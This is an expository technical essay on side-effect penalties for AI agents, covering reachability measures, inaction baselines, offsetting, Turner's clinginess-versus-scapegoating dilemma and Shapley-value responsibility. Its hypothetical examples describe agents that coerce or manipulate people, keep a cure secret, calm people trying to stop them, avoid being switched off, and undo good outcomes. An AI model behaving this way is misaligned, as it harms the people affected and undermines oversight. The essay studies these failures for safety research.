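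In the two-state example, with $\gamma$ still at 0.9, the reference agent is in the state where somebody has eaten the food after one step. It can't get a full plate back, so the task that needs one is worth 0. An agent that has held on to the full plate is one step away from the other goal, the state where the food has been eaten, so that goal is worth 0.9 to it. An agent that let the food go is already in that state, so the goal is worth 1.

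| | Holding on to the plate | Letting the food go |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over the later steps, without the filter | $0.855\beta$ | $0.45\beta$ |
| Reward over the later steps, with the filter | $0.405\beta$ | $0.45\beta$ |

The filter leaves the value of letting go unchanged and more than halves the value of holding on.

Krakovna and colleagues show that the future-task method and relative reachability produce the same incentives in a world without chance, although the two look quite different. For any goal, the future-task reward equals the reference agent's reachability minus the amount by which the real agent falls short of it, and relative reachability is the average of those shortfalls. The real agent can't affect the reference agent, so it can raise its reward only by reducing the shortfall. The future-task method therefore shares the weakness in the sushi count. With little discounting,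 a robot that takes the dish loses hardly any reward.

Naiff and Goel rewrite the reward as an impact measure, which shows that a delay in reaching a state matters more if that state was only a few steps away in the baseline.

### Why no policy beats the default

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the filtered reward creates no interference incentive in deterministic worlds, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They had to show that, with the task reward set to zero, no policy $\pi$ scores higher than the baseline policy $\pi'$. Write $n$ for the number of steps the real agent needs to reach the goal of task $i$ from its state at step $T$, and $n'$ for the number the reference agent needs. The main steps are then

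$$\begin{aligned}
W_\pi(s_0) &= \beta\,(1-\gamma) \sum_{T \ge 0} \gamma^T \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')} \\
&\le \beta\,(1-\gamma) \sum_{T \ge 0} \gamma^T \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{n'} \\
&= W_{\pi'}(s_0)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line gives the agent's score. At each step $T$, we multiply the value of every later task by the probability $F(i)$ that the task comes next, and add the results. We then multiply the sum by $\beta$ and by $1-\gamma$, the chance that the current task ends at this step, and discount the total because it lies $T$ steps ahead.

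The middle line replaces the slower agent's number of steps with the reference agent's. The slower agent either is the reference agent or takes longer, so it needs at least as many steps. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller ($0.9^3$ is less than $0.9^2$), so the replacement can only increase each term or leave it unchanged.

The last line follows because an agent that uses the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent. Both need $n'$ steps and neither waits for the other, so the middle line equals that agent's score, and no policy scores higher than the baseline policy. This holds for every $\beta$ and every set of probabilities for the later tasks. Without the filter, the incentive disappeared only when one task was much more likely than the other.

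The proof allows ties, so an agent may still interfere if it loses no reward by doing so. The proof also depends on several assumptions besides the absence of chance, including that somebody supplies the baseline policy and that every later task consists of reaching one particular state. Krakovna and colleagues think the restriction on tasks is mild, because many complicated tasks break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that keeps two vases intact for separate tasks has also kept them intact for a task that needs both.

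A less obvious assumption is that the current task never reaches a final state. The proof gives every step the weight $1-\gamma$, but the full method gives a final state the weight 1 because the next task is then certain to begin. An agent that can finish while the plate is still full receives the whole value of a full plate, and its total leaves out the steps after the meal. It may therefore score higher by rushing to the end than by following the default.

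### Saving the vase and putting it back

These results concern agents with no task reward. Krakovna and colleagues showed how adding a reward can cause problems, using a version of the restaurant example in which the object on the belt is a vase. The vase will fall off the end and break if left alone, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. Because the vase would have broken had the robot done nothing, an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. If the robot is penalised for that deviation at every step, it can collect the 50 points and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

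Suppose the deviation measure adds 1 for each step the vase is safe, 15 steps remain after the rescue, and putting the vase back takes 1 point of effort. For simplicity, assume the vase breaks as soon as the robot puts it back.

| $\beta$ | Save it and keep it safe | Save it and put it back | Leave it alone | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.2 | 48.95 | 0 | Keeps the vase safe |
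| 1 | 34 | 48 | 0 | Puts it back |
| 60 | −910 | −11 | 0 | Never touches it |

The robot keeps the vase safe only if $\beta$ is below about 0.07. It puts the vase back at weights between that limit and 49, and doesn't save it above 49. A weight below 0.07 would hardly restrain the robot from doing other damage, and the limit falls the longer the robot stays in service. When Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with a penalty based on distance from this baseline, the agents put the vase back at low weights and left it alone at high ones.

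Relative reachability avoids the problem without discounting. A robot that has saved the vase could still break it, so it has lost no options and receives no penalty. With discounting, the robot is penalised slightly at every step because the broken-vase state is one step away rather than already reached. In a three-state version of the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is $\beta/30$ per step. If $\beta$ is 1 and breaking the vase takes 1 point of effort, the robot gains by breaking it whenever more than 30 steps remain.

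The robot makes the same movement to take the sushi as to save the vase, and in the simulation the two cases differ only in the 50-point reward. A penalty that ignores the task therefore can't discourage taking the sushi without also discouraging saving the vase.

Arbital gives a much worse case of offsetting. An AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and its measure of impact includes the global death rate. After curing cancer, it kills enough people to return the death rate to what it would have been. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can be especially harmful, because people have since made decisions that rely on it. A robot that removed a footbridge a year after building it could strand people who had moved across the river.

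Some offsetting is desirable, however. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the means of doing a task, such as the open door, from its consequences, such as the intact vase. The consequences are often the reason for wanting the task done, but designers usually reward only the moment of completion, so nothing in the reward balances the penalty on the consequences.

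### Paying for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest supplying the missing reward. Instead of getting 50 points for saving the vase, the robot could get 5 points for every step in which the vase is safe. With $\beta$ at 1, it gains a net 4 points at each such step, and putting the vase back would end those gains. With $\beta$ above 5, the robot does better by not saving the vase at all. No value of $\beta$ makes saving the vase and then putting it back the best option. They think it is fair to expect designers to supply such a reward, since designers should at least be able to describe what counts as having done the task.

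Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to avoid being switched off. And a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. The vase robot, for example, receives a net 4 points per step, so it gains by keeping its owner away from the vase in case the owner drops it. The baseline doesn't prevent this, because in the baseline the vase is already broken. The task reward now causes the behaviour that the baseline was meant to remove.

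Another remedy keeps the one-time reward and restarts the baseline whenever the robot receives a reward. Once the robot has its 50 points, it is compared with a robot that does nothing from that moment on. The vase is safe in that world too, so the robot incurs no penalty for leaving it safe, and putting it back would count as a deviation. The method needs rewards to be rare, but designers often speed up learning by giving an agent small rewards for progress, and each of those would restart the baseline.

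Restarting the baseline also removes earlier damage from the comparison. If the robot broke a plate on its way to the vase, the plate is already broken in the new baseline, so the robot is no longer penalised for it. Damage that the robot has set in motion but that hasn't happened by the time the reward arrives would never be penalised, unless the robot also runs an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if it does nothing from then on.

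Armstrong and Levinstein faced a similar difficulty, since an AI with no impact is useless. They tried exempting the wanted effect from the comparison. Suppose an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce whether that stock did best. If the AI stays off, the stock is picked at random. The penalty compares a world where the AI's pick did best with a world where the random pick did best. The owners get rich in both, so their wealth doesn't count as impact, but the AI seizing control of the stock exchange would. This works because success was possible without the AI, even if the chance was only one in a thousand.

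They also consider an asteroid on course for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the Earth is a very large change. So they divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving the right answer has almost no impact. Bob works out the other coordinate and considers only worlds where Alice is off. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either can find out that the other is on.

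A broader exemption, covering everything that follows from the completed task, would allow too much. In Arbital's example, an AI has to paint all cars pink. People will notice their pink cars, and the AI shouldn't try to prevent that. But if the paint consists of machines that copy themselves, the spread of those machines also follows from the paint job. Separating these two consequences seems to require knowing which one is bad, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

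Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal causes, but could undo anything else it had done. The vase would stay safe and the robot could still close the door. The proposal needs an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal state. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues still considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

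Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over that period only. A robot could then close the door it had just opened and would have no reason to remove last year's footbridge, but it would miss any harm that occurred after that period. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which shortens the period to a single step.

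## What if people act differently because of what the agent did?

Comparing with inaction removes clinginess only where people would have behaved the same way whether or not the agent acted. The sushi customer eats regardless of what the robot does, but most people respond to what happens around them. If a robot pushes a vase along a table, somebody who couldn't reach it before might now break it. The vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the initial inaction baseline penalises the robot for the breakage. The robot can avoid that penalty by stopping the person. Krakovna pointed out this gap in 2018.

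That year Turner tried to separate an agent's own effects from those that other people choose to cause in response. He found a rule that does this, at least in theory, and it removes the agent's reason to restrain people. But it also lets the agent escape the penalty by getting people to cause the effects for it, which he called *scapegoating*. Turner came to suspect that a designer has to accept either clinginess or scapegoating.

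### The game and its assumptions

Turner modelled the problem as a game between a human, Hugh Mann, and a machine, Ma Sheen. Hugh can represent one person or everyone else in the world. At each step, both players choose an action, which may be the no-op, and both can see each other's earlier actions. The aim is to identify which of the side effects that result from their actions the machine should be held responsible for.

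The approach makes strong assumptions, starting with a machine that knows everything and so perfectly predicts the results of any action and what any person will do. It also assumes the machine can identify every agent around it, which Turner thought would be hard to do reliably, though he saw no way to avoid the requirement. Finally, it assumes side effects are separate events that happen to particular objects at particular times, such as a particular vase breaking at step 3.

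The machine must also reason sensibly about what people would have done in circumstances that never arose. Some of the comparisons below imagine a world where the machine did nothing, but a person behaves as if they had seen it act. If human behaviour follows strictly from its causes, that world is contradictory, and it isn't obvious what it means to reason about it. Turner assumed the machine could do this somehow.

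Let $E(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of immediate and delayed effects that follow when the person uses policy $\pi_H$ and the machine, which we call the robot, uses policy $\pi_M$. If the robot follows $\pi_M$ for $t$ steps and then does nothing, its policy is $\pi_M^{:t}$, so $\pi_M^{:0}$ means doing nothing at all. For two sets $A$ and $B$, $A \setminus B$ is the set of elements of $A$ that are not in $B$.

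### One choice

In the simplest game the robot chooses once and play ends. Turner's example has two buttons. One razes a city and gains the robot 0.001 points, and the other does nothing. The penalty can cover whatever happens if the robot acts but not if it stays idle:

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0})$$

This is the ordinary comparison with inaction, and it gives the right answer here. The city is destroyed only in the world where the robot presses the button. The person can't respond to the robot's choice within the same turn, so whatever they do that turn happens in both worlds and adds nothing to the robot's penalty.

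### Repeated choices that don't affect each other

In the next case, both players act many times, but no action changes what anyone can do later or what those later actions would lead to. The actions are like buttons that always work and each always do the same thing, some at the next step and some after a longer delay.

Suppose the robot presses a green button and the person, after seeing this, presses a red one that floods the basement. If the robot had done nothing, the person would not have pressed the red button. Under the ordinary comparison, the flood therefore counts as the robot's impact, although the person was free not to press the button.

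Turner's repair changes the world that the penalty subtracts. The robot does nothing there, but the person behaves as if they had seen it carry out its plan. With $\pi_H \mid \pi_M$ for the behaviour that the person would choose after seeing that plan, the robot answers for

$$E(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\; \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\; \pi_M^{:0})$$

The person now presses the red button in both worlds, so the flood happens in both and adds nothing to the robot's penalty. The robot is still penalised for whatever the green button does.

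### The general case

The fix works only because the red button is there whatever the robot does. In ordinary life, one person's action often gives someone else the chance to act, as with the vase.

Suppose the robot pushes the vase to the left at step 1, to get at a box behind it, and lifts the box at step 2. The push brings the vase within the person's reach, and at step 2 the person breaks it. In the imagined world, the robot does nothing and the person behaves as if they had seen the push. They reach for a vase that isn't there, so nothing breaks. The breakage appears only in the world where the robot acted, so the robot loses points for the person's decision.

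Turner's solution is to check the plan one action at a time. At each step the robot compares acting with stopping just before that action, and it treats everything up to then, including people's responses, as given. One way to write this is

$$\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t-1},\; \pi_M^{:t}\big) \setminus E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t-1},\; \pi_M^{:t-1}\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the plan and the large $\bigcup$ collects the results from all of them. The person behaves identically in the two worlds being compared, namely as they would if the robot had stopped after step $t-1$. The robot's action at step $t$ is the only thing that differs.

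For the vase, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Effects if the robot acts | Effects subtracted | Counted against the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, with an idle robot and a person who saw no push | Vase moved, vase broken, box lifted | None | Vase moved, vase broken, box lifted |
| Whole plan, with an idle robot and a person who behaves as if they saw the push | Vase moved, vase broken, box lifted | None, as the vase is out of reach | Vase moved, vase broken, box lifted |
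| Step 1 alone | Vase moved | None | Vase moved |
| Step 2 alone | Vase moved, vase broken, box lifted | Vase moved, vase broken | Box lifted |

The step-by-step version never penalises the robot for the broken vase, because the two worlds it compares never differ in how the person has responded. At step 1 the person has not yet responded to the push, so the vase is whole in both worlds. By step 2 the push has already happened in both worlds, so the person breaks the vase in both.

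### Pushing a vase off a table and catching it

As it stands, the formula can penalise the robot for things that never happen. Suppose the robot pushes a vase off a table at step 1 and is certain to catch it at step 2. In the comparison for step 1, the robot pushes the vase and then stops, so the vase hits the floor. "Vase broken at step 3" goes into the collection even though the robot has actually caught the vase. The same fault would affect any job that is dangerous to leave half done, such as surgery.

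The correction keeps only the effects that also occur when the robot carries out the whole plan:

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \;\cap\; \bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t-1},\; \pi_M^{:t}\big) \setminus E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t-1},\; \pi_M^{:t-1}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\cap$ means "found in both". The vase doesn't break under the full plan, so the breakage drops out.

An effect has to match exactly, down to the time step, so the robot can't avoid a penalty for damage just because something similar was going to happen anyway. In Turner's example, an asteroid is on course for Earth. If the robot wrecks a building a day before the asteroid would have destroyed it, the damage still counts against the robot, because the two events happen at different times and in different ways.

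The robot also can't avoid the penalty by changing when the vase breaks. Suppose it pushes the vase, which would then break at step 3, but nudges it at step 2 so that it breaks at step 4 instead. The breakage at step 3 isn't counted because it never happens. The breakage at step 4 is counted in the comparison for step 2, because it actually happens and wouldn't have happened then without the nudge, so the robot is penalised once for one broken vase. But if a child had pushed the vase and the robot's sleeve had merely brushed it on the way down, the same calculation would still penalise the robot for the breakage.

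The method is not especially expensive by the standards of such schemes. A ten-step plan needs two simulations per step and one of the whole plan, 21 in all, and that number stays the same whether the room holds one person or a thousand. (Each simulation of a thousand people is of course more work.)

Turner originally designed the method to repair whitelisting, and it is easy to apply here. A child's accident now changes the robot's beliefs equally in both simulations, so its effect cancels out, whereas an accident the robot causes appears only in the simulation where it acts. The same subtraction works in the learned-space version.

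### How much rests on the assumptions

The rule treats people's choices differently from everything else, so it matters who counts as a person. Suppose a dog, rather than a colleague, breaks the vase after the robot moves it. If the robot has classed the dog as an agent, it attributes the breakage to the dog. If it has classed the dog as part of the environment, the dog's lunge counts as a physical consequence of moving the vase, and the robot receives the full penalty. The same question arises for other AI systems and for companies, whose decisions come partly from people and partly from procedures.

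Krakovna welcomed the formula but wanted to replace the human in it with the whole environment, because natural processes react to an agent too. That would solve the problem with the dog. It would also blur the distinction the method depends on, between physical consequences and reactions, because a falling vase is in a sense the environment's reaction to a push. Someone would have to decide where to draw that line.

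She also doubted that any real system could supply the causal knowledge the method needs. The agent isn't penalised for effects the model fails to foresee, so it would have a reason to work through long chains of small events that are hard to predict. Turner accepted that this was a lot to ask, but he had wanted to find out whether the problem could be solved with unlimited knowledge before worrying about how to do it with less. A weaker version might compare how likely an effect is with and without the agent's action, but he left that for later.

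Even if the agent knew everything, the rule would assign responsibility oddly. In the example of the California forest fire, the rule holds the agent responsible if it lights the fire itself, or if it does something trivial that leads to a fire through a long chain of natural events. But if the agent deliberately persuades somebody to light the fire, the rule attributes the fire to that person and doesn't penalise the agent. Most people would hold the agent responsible for a fire it persuaded somebody to light, but not for one that followed from a trivial act.

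### Getting other people to do it

Turner concluded that the measure becomes useless if the agent can influence people, because the agent can get them to do whatever it would be penalised for doing itself.

How the agent would manage this depends on what it can affect. It may be able to change people's surroundings but not how they make decisions. Turner called this separation a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. The agent can still coerce people with threats. For example, it could tell a colleague to knock down a wall or see the whole building burn, and the colleague would knock down the wall. If the agent can also change how people make decisions, it can coerce them more directly, for instance by tampering with their brains.

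The correction for prevented effects makes the penalty for threats particularly small. Suppose the agent gets a colleague to demolish a wall by threatening to burn down a building. Because the threat works, the agent never burns the building and isn't penalised for it. The formula treats the demolition as the colleague's free choice, so it penalises the agent only for sending the message.

The opposite policy holds the agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions, including other people's reactions. This removes the agent's incentive to use threats but gives it one to keep people from acting. In a discussion of Turner's analysis, a reader imagined an AI that develops a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because if it told anyone, doctors would cure a great many people, and that would count as a side effect. Turner agreed that this might happen but expected worse failures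 to be more likely. The reader also imagined an AI that foresees people taking drastic action to stop it, and manipulates them into staying calm because their action would count as its impact.

Two examples with invented numbers illustrate both sides. One robot earns 50 points for installing a coffee machine in a common room. People will then rearrange the furniture around it, causing 40 points of side effects, but the robot can prevent this by locking the room and losing 5 points. Another robot earns 50 points for running a cable into the next office. Drilling through the wall counts as 60 points of damage, but persuading a colleague to drill takes only 2 points of effort.

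| | Robot answers for reactions | Robot doesn't answer for reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Install the machine, leave the room open | 10 | 50 |
| Install the machine, lock the room | 45 | 45 |
| Drill through the wall | −10 | −10 |
| Get the colleague to drill | −12 | 48 |
| Leave the wall alone | 0 | 0 |

Whether or not the robots are penalised for how people react to their actions, only one of the two cases turns out right. With the penalty, one robot leaves the wall alone, but the other locks the room. Without it, the room stays open, but the colleague drills the hole.

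Turner therefore placed impact measures on a continuum. At one end, the agent is responsible for whatever anybody does as a result of its actions, so it gains by taking away their freedom to act. At the other end, it isn't responsible for what other people do, which is safe only if they can't be corrupted. He noted two exceptions. An agent whose goals are already right should stay harmless under the step-by-step rule, because it has no use for scapegoats, and it would protect things from other people only as far as its own plans required. However, such an agent least needs a penalty. An agent that can't reach into people's minds also gains nothing by threatening somebody known to be indifferent between all outcomes, but no real person is that indifferent.

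### Is restraining people a large effect in itself?

Krakovna questioned the first half of the dilemma, arguing that putting people in stasis is an enormous change to the world, so a decent impact measure should penalise it heavily. An agent that was also penalised for people's reactions to its actions might then minimise its penalty by not influencing them unduly, which would be a good result.

In the coffee machine example, her argument works only if the penalty for locking the room is larger than the penalty for the reactions it prevents. If locking the room lost the robot 45 points instead of 5, it would score 5 by locking it and 10 by leaving it open, so it would leave people alone. With that one change, the rule that holds robots responsible for people's reactions gets both cases right. However, the penalty for reactions can keep growing. If people go on rearranging the room for years,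 it may rise from 40 points to 400, while the penalty for the lock stays at 45.

Turner's formula can't measure this restraint because it counts only what the robot's action adds to the world, not what it takes away. It therefore misses the fact that nobody moved the furniture. To count that, the penalty would have to compare what people do with what they would have done by default. But then the robot would be penalised for every departure from the default, including those that come from doing its job properly. If the staff used to walk to a café at eleven and now stay in for coffee, the robot could reduce its penalty by getting them to go back to the café. Turner could not see how to treat stopping people as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

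Turner sketched a version in which the agent would compare the changes happening at each moment with those that would be happening if it had never acted, and lose points for any difference, including differences in how people act. He thought this might avoid both manipulation and stasis, and might even improve on whitelisting. But it would do so by tying the world to one particular history, which he considered another kind of clinginess.

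Krakovna had two objections to the sketch. First, for complicated tasks, where the designers can't say in advance what the agent should do, the approach would rule out the unexpected solutions that make an agent worth having. Second, it would still lead to offsetting. If the agent deflects the asteroid, the following centuries are full of human activity, while in the default history there is none, so the agent would have a reason to end that activity.

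Krakovna suspected that the real choice was between two baselines with different faults. An agent that compares its whole course of action with inaction is penalised for what it manipulates people into doing, but it may undo its own work. An agent that compares one action at a time has less reason to undo anything, but it can act through people. She suggested that some combination of the two might avoid both faults. Her version is more hopeful than Turner's because it attributes the problem to two particular baselines, so a third might avoid it, but neither of them had a solution at that point.

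### Coercion and ordinary influence

A designer could try to keep the step-by-step rule and add a separate penalty for manipulating people. Someone proposed this to Turner, who replied that manipulation is hard to define robustly because the concept involves contested ideas about free will.

Turner compared two cases in which a person breaks a vase. In the first, the agent forces the person to do it at gunpoint. In the second, the agent takes some action, and the person decides to break the vase for their own reasons. People can tell these cases apart, but Turner could find no way to distinguish them that doesn't already depend on a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

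The formula can't attribute the broken vase to the machine's drawing the gun. When the machine draws it, the person has not yet responded, so the comparison for that step contains a drawn gun and a whole vase. By the next step the gun is out in both worlds, and the vase breaks in both. The robot that moved a vase to reach a box is a case with the same structure, with "vase moved" in place of "gun drawn". Less extreme influences, such as bribes, lies, flattery, sales talk and sound medical advice, also change what people do.

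Asking about the agent's motive helps with some of these. The robot with the box would have moved the vase whether or not anyone then broke it, but a machine with a gun has no reason to draw it unless somebody gives in. One could try to build agents that never choose an action in order to get a particular response from people. This needs no list of forbidden kinds of influence, but it would stop an agent from giving advice in the hope that somebody takes it, which is much of what people want from AI systems. It also protects people only from deliberate influence. That is enough where people are hard to sway by accident, as most adults probably are in their politics, but not where an agent can do harm without intending to.

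Turner thought that penalising the agent for removing people from the scene was no more promising, since an agent that may not eliminate anyone can still coerce them. He ended more pessimistic than he began, though he had worked on the problem only briefly and thought he might well have missed something. He guessed that a better method would either control what each party knows in the imagined worlds or use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

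### Limiting reactions in advance

Turner soon required any impact measure to escape this trade-off. Later in 2018, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he recalled that the dilemma had looked like strong evidence that "impact" has no simple core. By then he believed that it has one, and that the mistake was to think in terms of effects on the world. He proposed penalising changes in what the agent can achieve. In the discussion that followed, he and Krakovna identified a form of clinginess that they had not distinguished in their earlier exchange.

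Turner's first worry was about a version of relative reachability that would count gains as well as losses, so that the agent would also lose points whenever any state became easier to reach. When people do something new in response to the agent, they nearly always make some state easier to reach. The agent would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from responding to it in a new way, which Turner thought might be the most intense clinginess possible.

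Krakovna answered that comparing one action at a time is enough to prevent this. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions to that action are part of the baseline for its next one. The agent is no longer penalised for those reactions, so it gains nothing by suppressing them.

She had in mind a slightly different comparison from the one in Turner's formula. The agent predicts what will follow if it takes an action and then does nothing, and it lets people react to that action in the prediction. In the earlier notation, the effects of step $t$ are

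$$E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t},\; \pi_M^{:t}\big) \setminus E\big(\pi_H \mid \pi_M^{:t-1},\; \pi_M^{:t-1}\big)$$

The only change is that the person in the left-hand world has now seen the robot's latest action. With the vase, the push at step 1 leads to a broken vase on the left and an untouched one on the right, so the robot pays for the breakage when it pushes. At step 2 the vase breaks on both sides. If the robot seized the person's arm at that point, it would get no points back. (Turner's correction for prevented effects would spoil this. If the robot paid only for what finally happens, saving the vase by force would cancel the charge.)

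The robot is penalised for people's reactions when it chooses an action, so it prefers actions to which people will respond less. Krakovna was unsure whether this counted as clinginess, but suggested calling it *ex ante* ("before the event") clinginess if it did. In *ex post* clinginess, the agent acts to hold people back after they have begun to respond. She thought the *ex ante* kind was desirable on the whole. A robot penalised in advance for the breakage might push the vase to the right, away from the person. It would also have no reason to make threats, because the wall that the colleague is going to knock down counts against it as soon as it makes the threat.

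Turner agreed that this property is good when a reasonable person acts on it, but he worried about unreasonable plans in which the agent restricts people's reactions beforehand as tightly as it can. Imagine an AI that earns 50 points for publishing the results of a drug trial. If it writes plainly, doctors change their prescriptions, so the AI loses 40 points for impact and scores 10. If it writes so obscurely that hardly anyone understands, it loses only 5 points for people's reactions and scores 45. The AI has then completed its task without restraining anyone, but most doctors are no better informed.

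This is a milder version of the secret cure. Penalising the agent in advance for people's reactions deters scapegoating and removes the reason to fight people who are already responding. The agent still has a reason to keep them from responding in the first place. That reason comes from the same term in the formula that deters scapegoating, so a designer can't simply delete the term. Krakovna's version still seems the better trade-off, because it gives a robot a reason to move the furniture at a quiet hour, as a considerate person would, and Turner's rule does not.

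Turner thought that a measure less sensitive to the exact details of the world would be less prone to these bad plans. To rule them out, he also wanted a check that each action serves the task and isn't a way round the penalty. He pointed out that scapegoating, strictly speaking, can arise only in a method that identifies certain things in the world as agents and assigns them responsibility. A measure without that category gives the agent no way to shift blame, but it also can't attribute people's decisions to the people who made them.

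## Can an outcome be divided between the agent and the people who reacted to it?

Turner suggested a penalty based on the Shapley value, which would penalise an agent for its share of a joint result, rather than for all of people's reactions to the agent or none of them. Most later research on dividing responsibility for outcomes had other aims, such as assigning blame after an accident, but its methods show what a divided penalty would do.

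### Sharing one broken vase

Suppose a vase worth 40 points breaks only if a machine moves it and a person then hits it. If both act, the vase breaks, but it would have stayed whole if either had not acted. Simply subtracting the vase's value with each action from its value without that action therefore assigns a 40-point loss to the machine and another to the person, which adds up to twice the damage.

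The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different calculation in 1953. It adds the players one at a time, records how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages each player's changes over every possible order. These orders don't represent the order in which the players acted.

| Order of joining | Added by the machine | Added by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, then person | 0 | 40 |
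| Person, then machine | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

For player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the result when only the players in $S$ take part, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those players come before $i$. The shares add up to the whole. Players who contribute equally get equal shares, and a player who never changes the result gets nothing.

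### What a half charge does

Charging an agent for half of an outcome can produce both of the faults it was meant to balance. In the earlier examples, one robot installs a coffee machine and can lock the room to prevent 40 points of rearranged furniture. Another can talk a colleague into doing 60 points of damage to a wall. If each robot counts as one player and the people around it count together as a second, each robot's share is a half.

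| | Full charge | Half charge | No charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the machine, leave the room open | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Install the machine, lock the room | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Get the colleague to drill | −12 | 18 | 48 |
| Leave the wall alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each robot is penalised for half the damage, one locks the room and the other gets its colleague to drill. No other fraction prevents both. The room stays open only if the first robot is penalised for at most an eighth of the damage, and the wall stays intact only if the second is penalised for at least four fifths. Between those fractions, both robots misbehave. With different numbers, a fraction that prevents both might happen to exist, but a designer couldn't count on it.

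The Shapley share also depends on how many people are involved. If the drilling needed nine colleagues as well as the robot, and would fail if any of them were missing, the robot's share would fall to a tenth, or 6 points. The robot would therefore gain by spreading harmful work across more people. If the robot instead moves a vase to where any one of nine people would break it, its share is nine tenths, because it completes the damage in every order except those where it joins first. It then has almost as strong a reason to clear the room as if it were penalised for all the damage.

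Threats make no difference to the shares. If the machine moves the vase within reach and orders the person at gunpoint to hit it, each is still assigned 20 points, because the calculation depends only on what happens when each of them plays their part. If the vase was already within reach, the blow alone breaks it, so the person is assigned all 40 points and the machine none, even though it drew the gun. A designer could describe the person's part as "hits the vase if threatened", which would make the threat necessary but raise the machine's share only to half.

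### Two cars on a snowy road

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, put a Shapley share directly into what an agent tries to maximise:

$$u_i = \text{payoff}_i - \lambda \cdot D_i$$

$D_i$ is agent $i$'s share of responsibility for a bad outcome, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, as $\beta$ does in an impact measure. The designer has to name the bad outcome in advance, so the formula doesn't penalise change in general. Mu and Najib wanted agents that weigh responsibility against reward, but their formula has the same form as an impact penalty.

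In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. To find $v(S)$, Mu and Najib keep the actions of the cars in $S$ as they were and assume that any other car takes the action most likely to prevent the crash.

| Cars held to not braking | Chance of a crash |
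|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is $\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$, and the second's is $\tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of crashing would have remained whatever the cars did. The first car bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. If the second car could always stop, the shares would be 0.4 and 0.6.

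Assigning a larger share of the damage to the more capable party has an ugly consequence for a robot and a person, though it seems reasonable for two cars. Suppose someone breaks their own vase while the robot, which could have seized their arm, stands idle. If the person still strikes the vase but the robot does its best to prevent the damage, the vase survives. It also survives if the robot still stands idle but the person does their best to prevent the damage. The vase breaks only when both act as they did, so the robot's share is half.

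The robot is now penalised 20 points for a vase it never touched, and it can avoid the penalty by seizing the arm. The clinginess that the inaction baseline had removed returns because the robot's conduct is compared with the action that would have done most to prevent the outcome. If $v(S)$ assumed instead that a robot outside $S$ does nothing, the robot's share would be zero. The Shapley value doesn't determine which assumption to use, so it can't replace the choice of a baseline.

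### Effects that pass through other people

Another approach is to trace how an action had its effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. Treatment E might have saved the patient because it is a better treatment, or only because the clinician would have reacted to it differently.

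To separate these possibilities, they compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everything else follows from that.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and later does what it really did, but the clinician acts as they would have in the world where it recommended E.

The *agent-specific effect* is the outcome in the third world minus the outcome in the second. Only the clinician's behaviour differs between the two, so the difference is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. The third world closely resembles Turner's, in which the robot does nothing but a person behaves as if they had seen it act.

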